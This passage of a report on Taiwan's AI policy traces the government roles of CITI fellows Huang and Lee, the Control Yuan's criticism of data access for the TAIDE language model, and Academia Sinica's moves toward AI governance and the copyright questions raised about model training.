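Between 2010 and 2015, before he led CITI, Huang was deputy executive secretary of the Cabinet's science and technology advisory group, where he helped with policy and funding for information technology. In May 2024, he and Lee went on loan to the government, Huang as minister of digital affairs and Lee as an adviser at the National Security Council, which advises the president.

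Lee, a CITI fellow, had started TAIDE, and Huang, another CITI fellow, now ran the ministry responsible for opening up government data. The Control Yuan blamed that ministry for neglecting the data TAIDE needed. Much of the delay, including the unused datasets of 2023, dated from before Huang's time, but the Control Yuan found in early 2025 that the ministry was still drafting a law to make data easier to use.

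Huang's deputy, Lin Yi-jing, had succeeded him as minister by 23 January 2026, when Lin gave a lecture on AI and academia. Huang is back at CITI as head of the security center. Lee was still at the National Security Council when he gave his speech on sovereign AI in April 2025.

Before he left for government, Lee advised investigators at the Control Yuan, which held expert meetings on language models in April 2024 and recorded his views as those of a CITI researcher. He estimated that Chinese made up about 2% of the text used to train the leading American models, and that Taiwan accounted for 1% of that 2%, or about one part in 5,000 of the total. The Control Yuan's report also quotes his advice to spend half the computing money on equipment and half on cloud services, so that Taiwan can keep up with new technology instead of pursuing the largest possible machine.

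By 2026 the government had started to build more permanent arrangements for AI policy. An AI Basic Act came into force in January, and in May the premier announced a national AI strategy committee, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Academia Sinica also wants to influence AI policy. When Chen Chien-jen became its president in June, he said he hoped Taiwan would become an international model for AI research and governance, according to 許's *陳建仁接任中研院長 拋5大政策方向「AI不是少數獨裁者的科技」* (2026).

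When Chen took questions from legislators on 20 July, 許忠信 praised the academy's written report for covering the risks of generative AI and how to manage them, according to the Legislative Yuan's *第11屆第5會期教育及文化委員會第21次全體委員會議* (2026). He also warned that Academia Sinica could infringe copyright when it trains its own models, because Taiwan's courts had not yet accepted the American argument that such training transforms the original work. TAIDE's team had tried to avoid this risk by asking for permission.

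Two days later, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan's looming AI literacy gap risks fueling misinformation* that the academy was preparing an AI policy proposal. It is unclear whether CITI staff are helping to write it, though in January 2026 洪尚程, a distinguished research fellow at CITI, spoke to the academy's academicians about AI trends and Taiwanese industry (*2026/01/16 「國內院士季會第73次會議」專題演講*, 2026). The concern Chuang describes is whether people know enough to judge if AI output is true. The academy's social scientists and lawyers may have more to contribute on that than its engineers.
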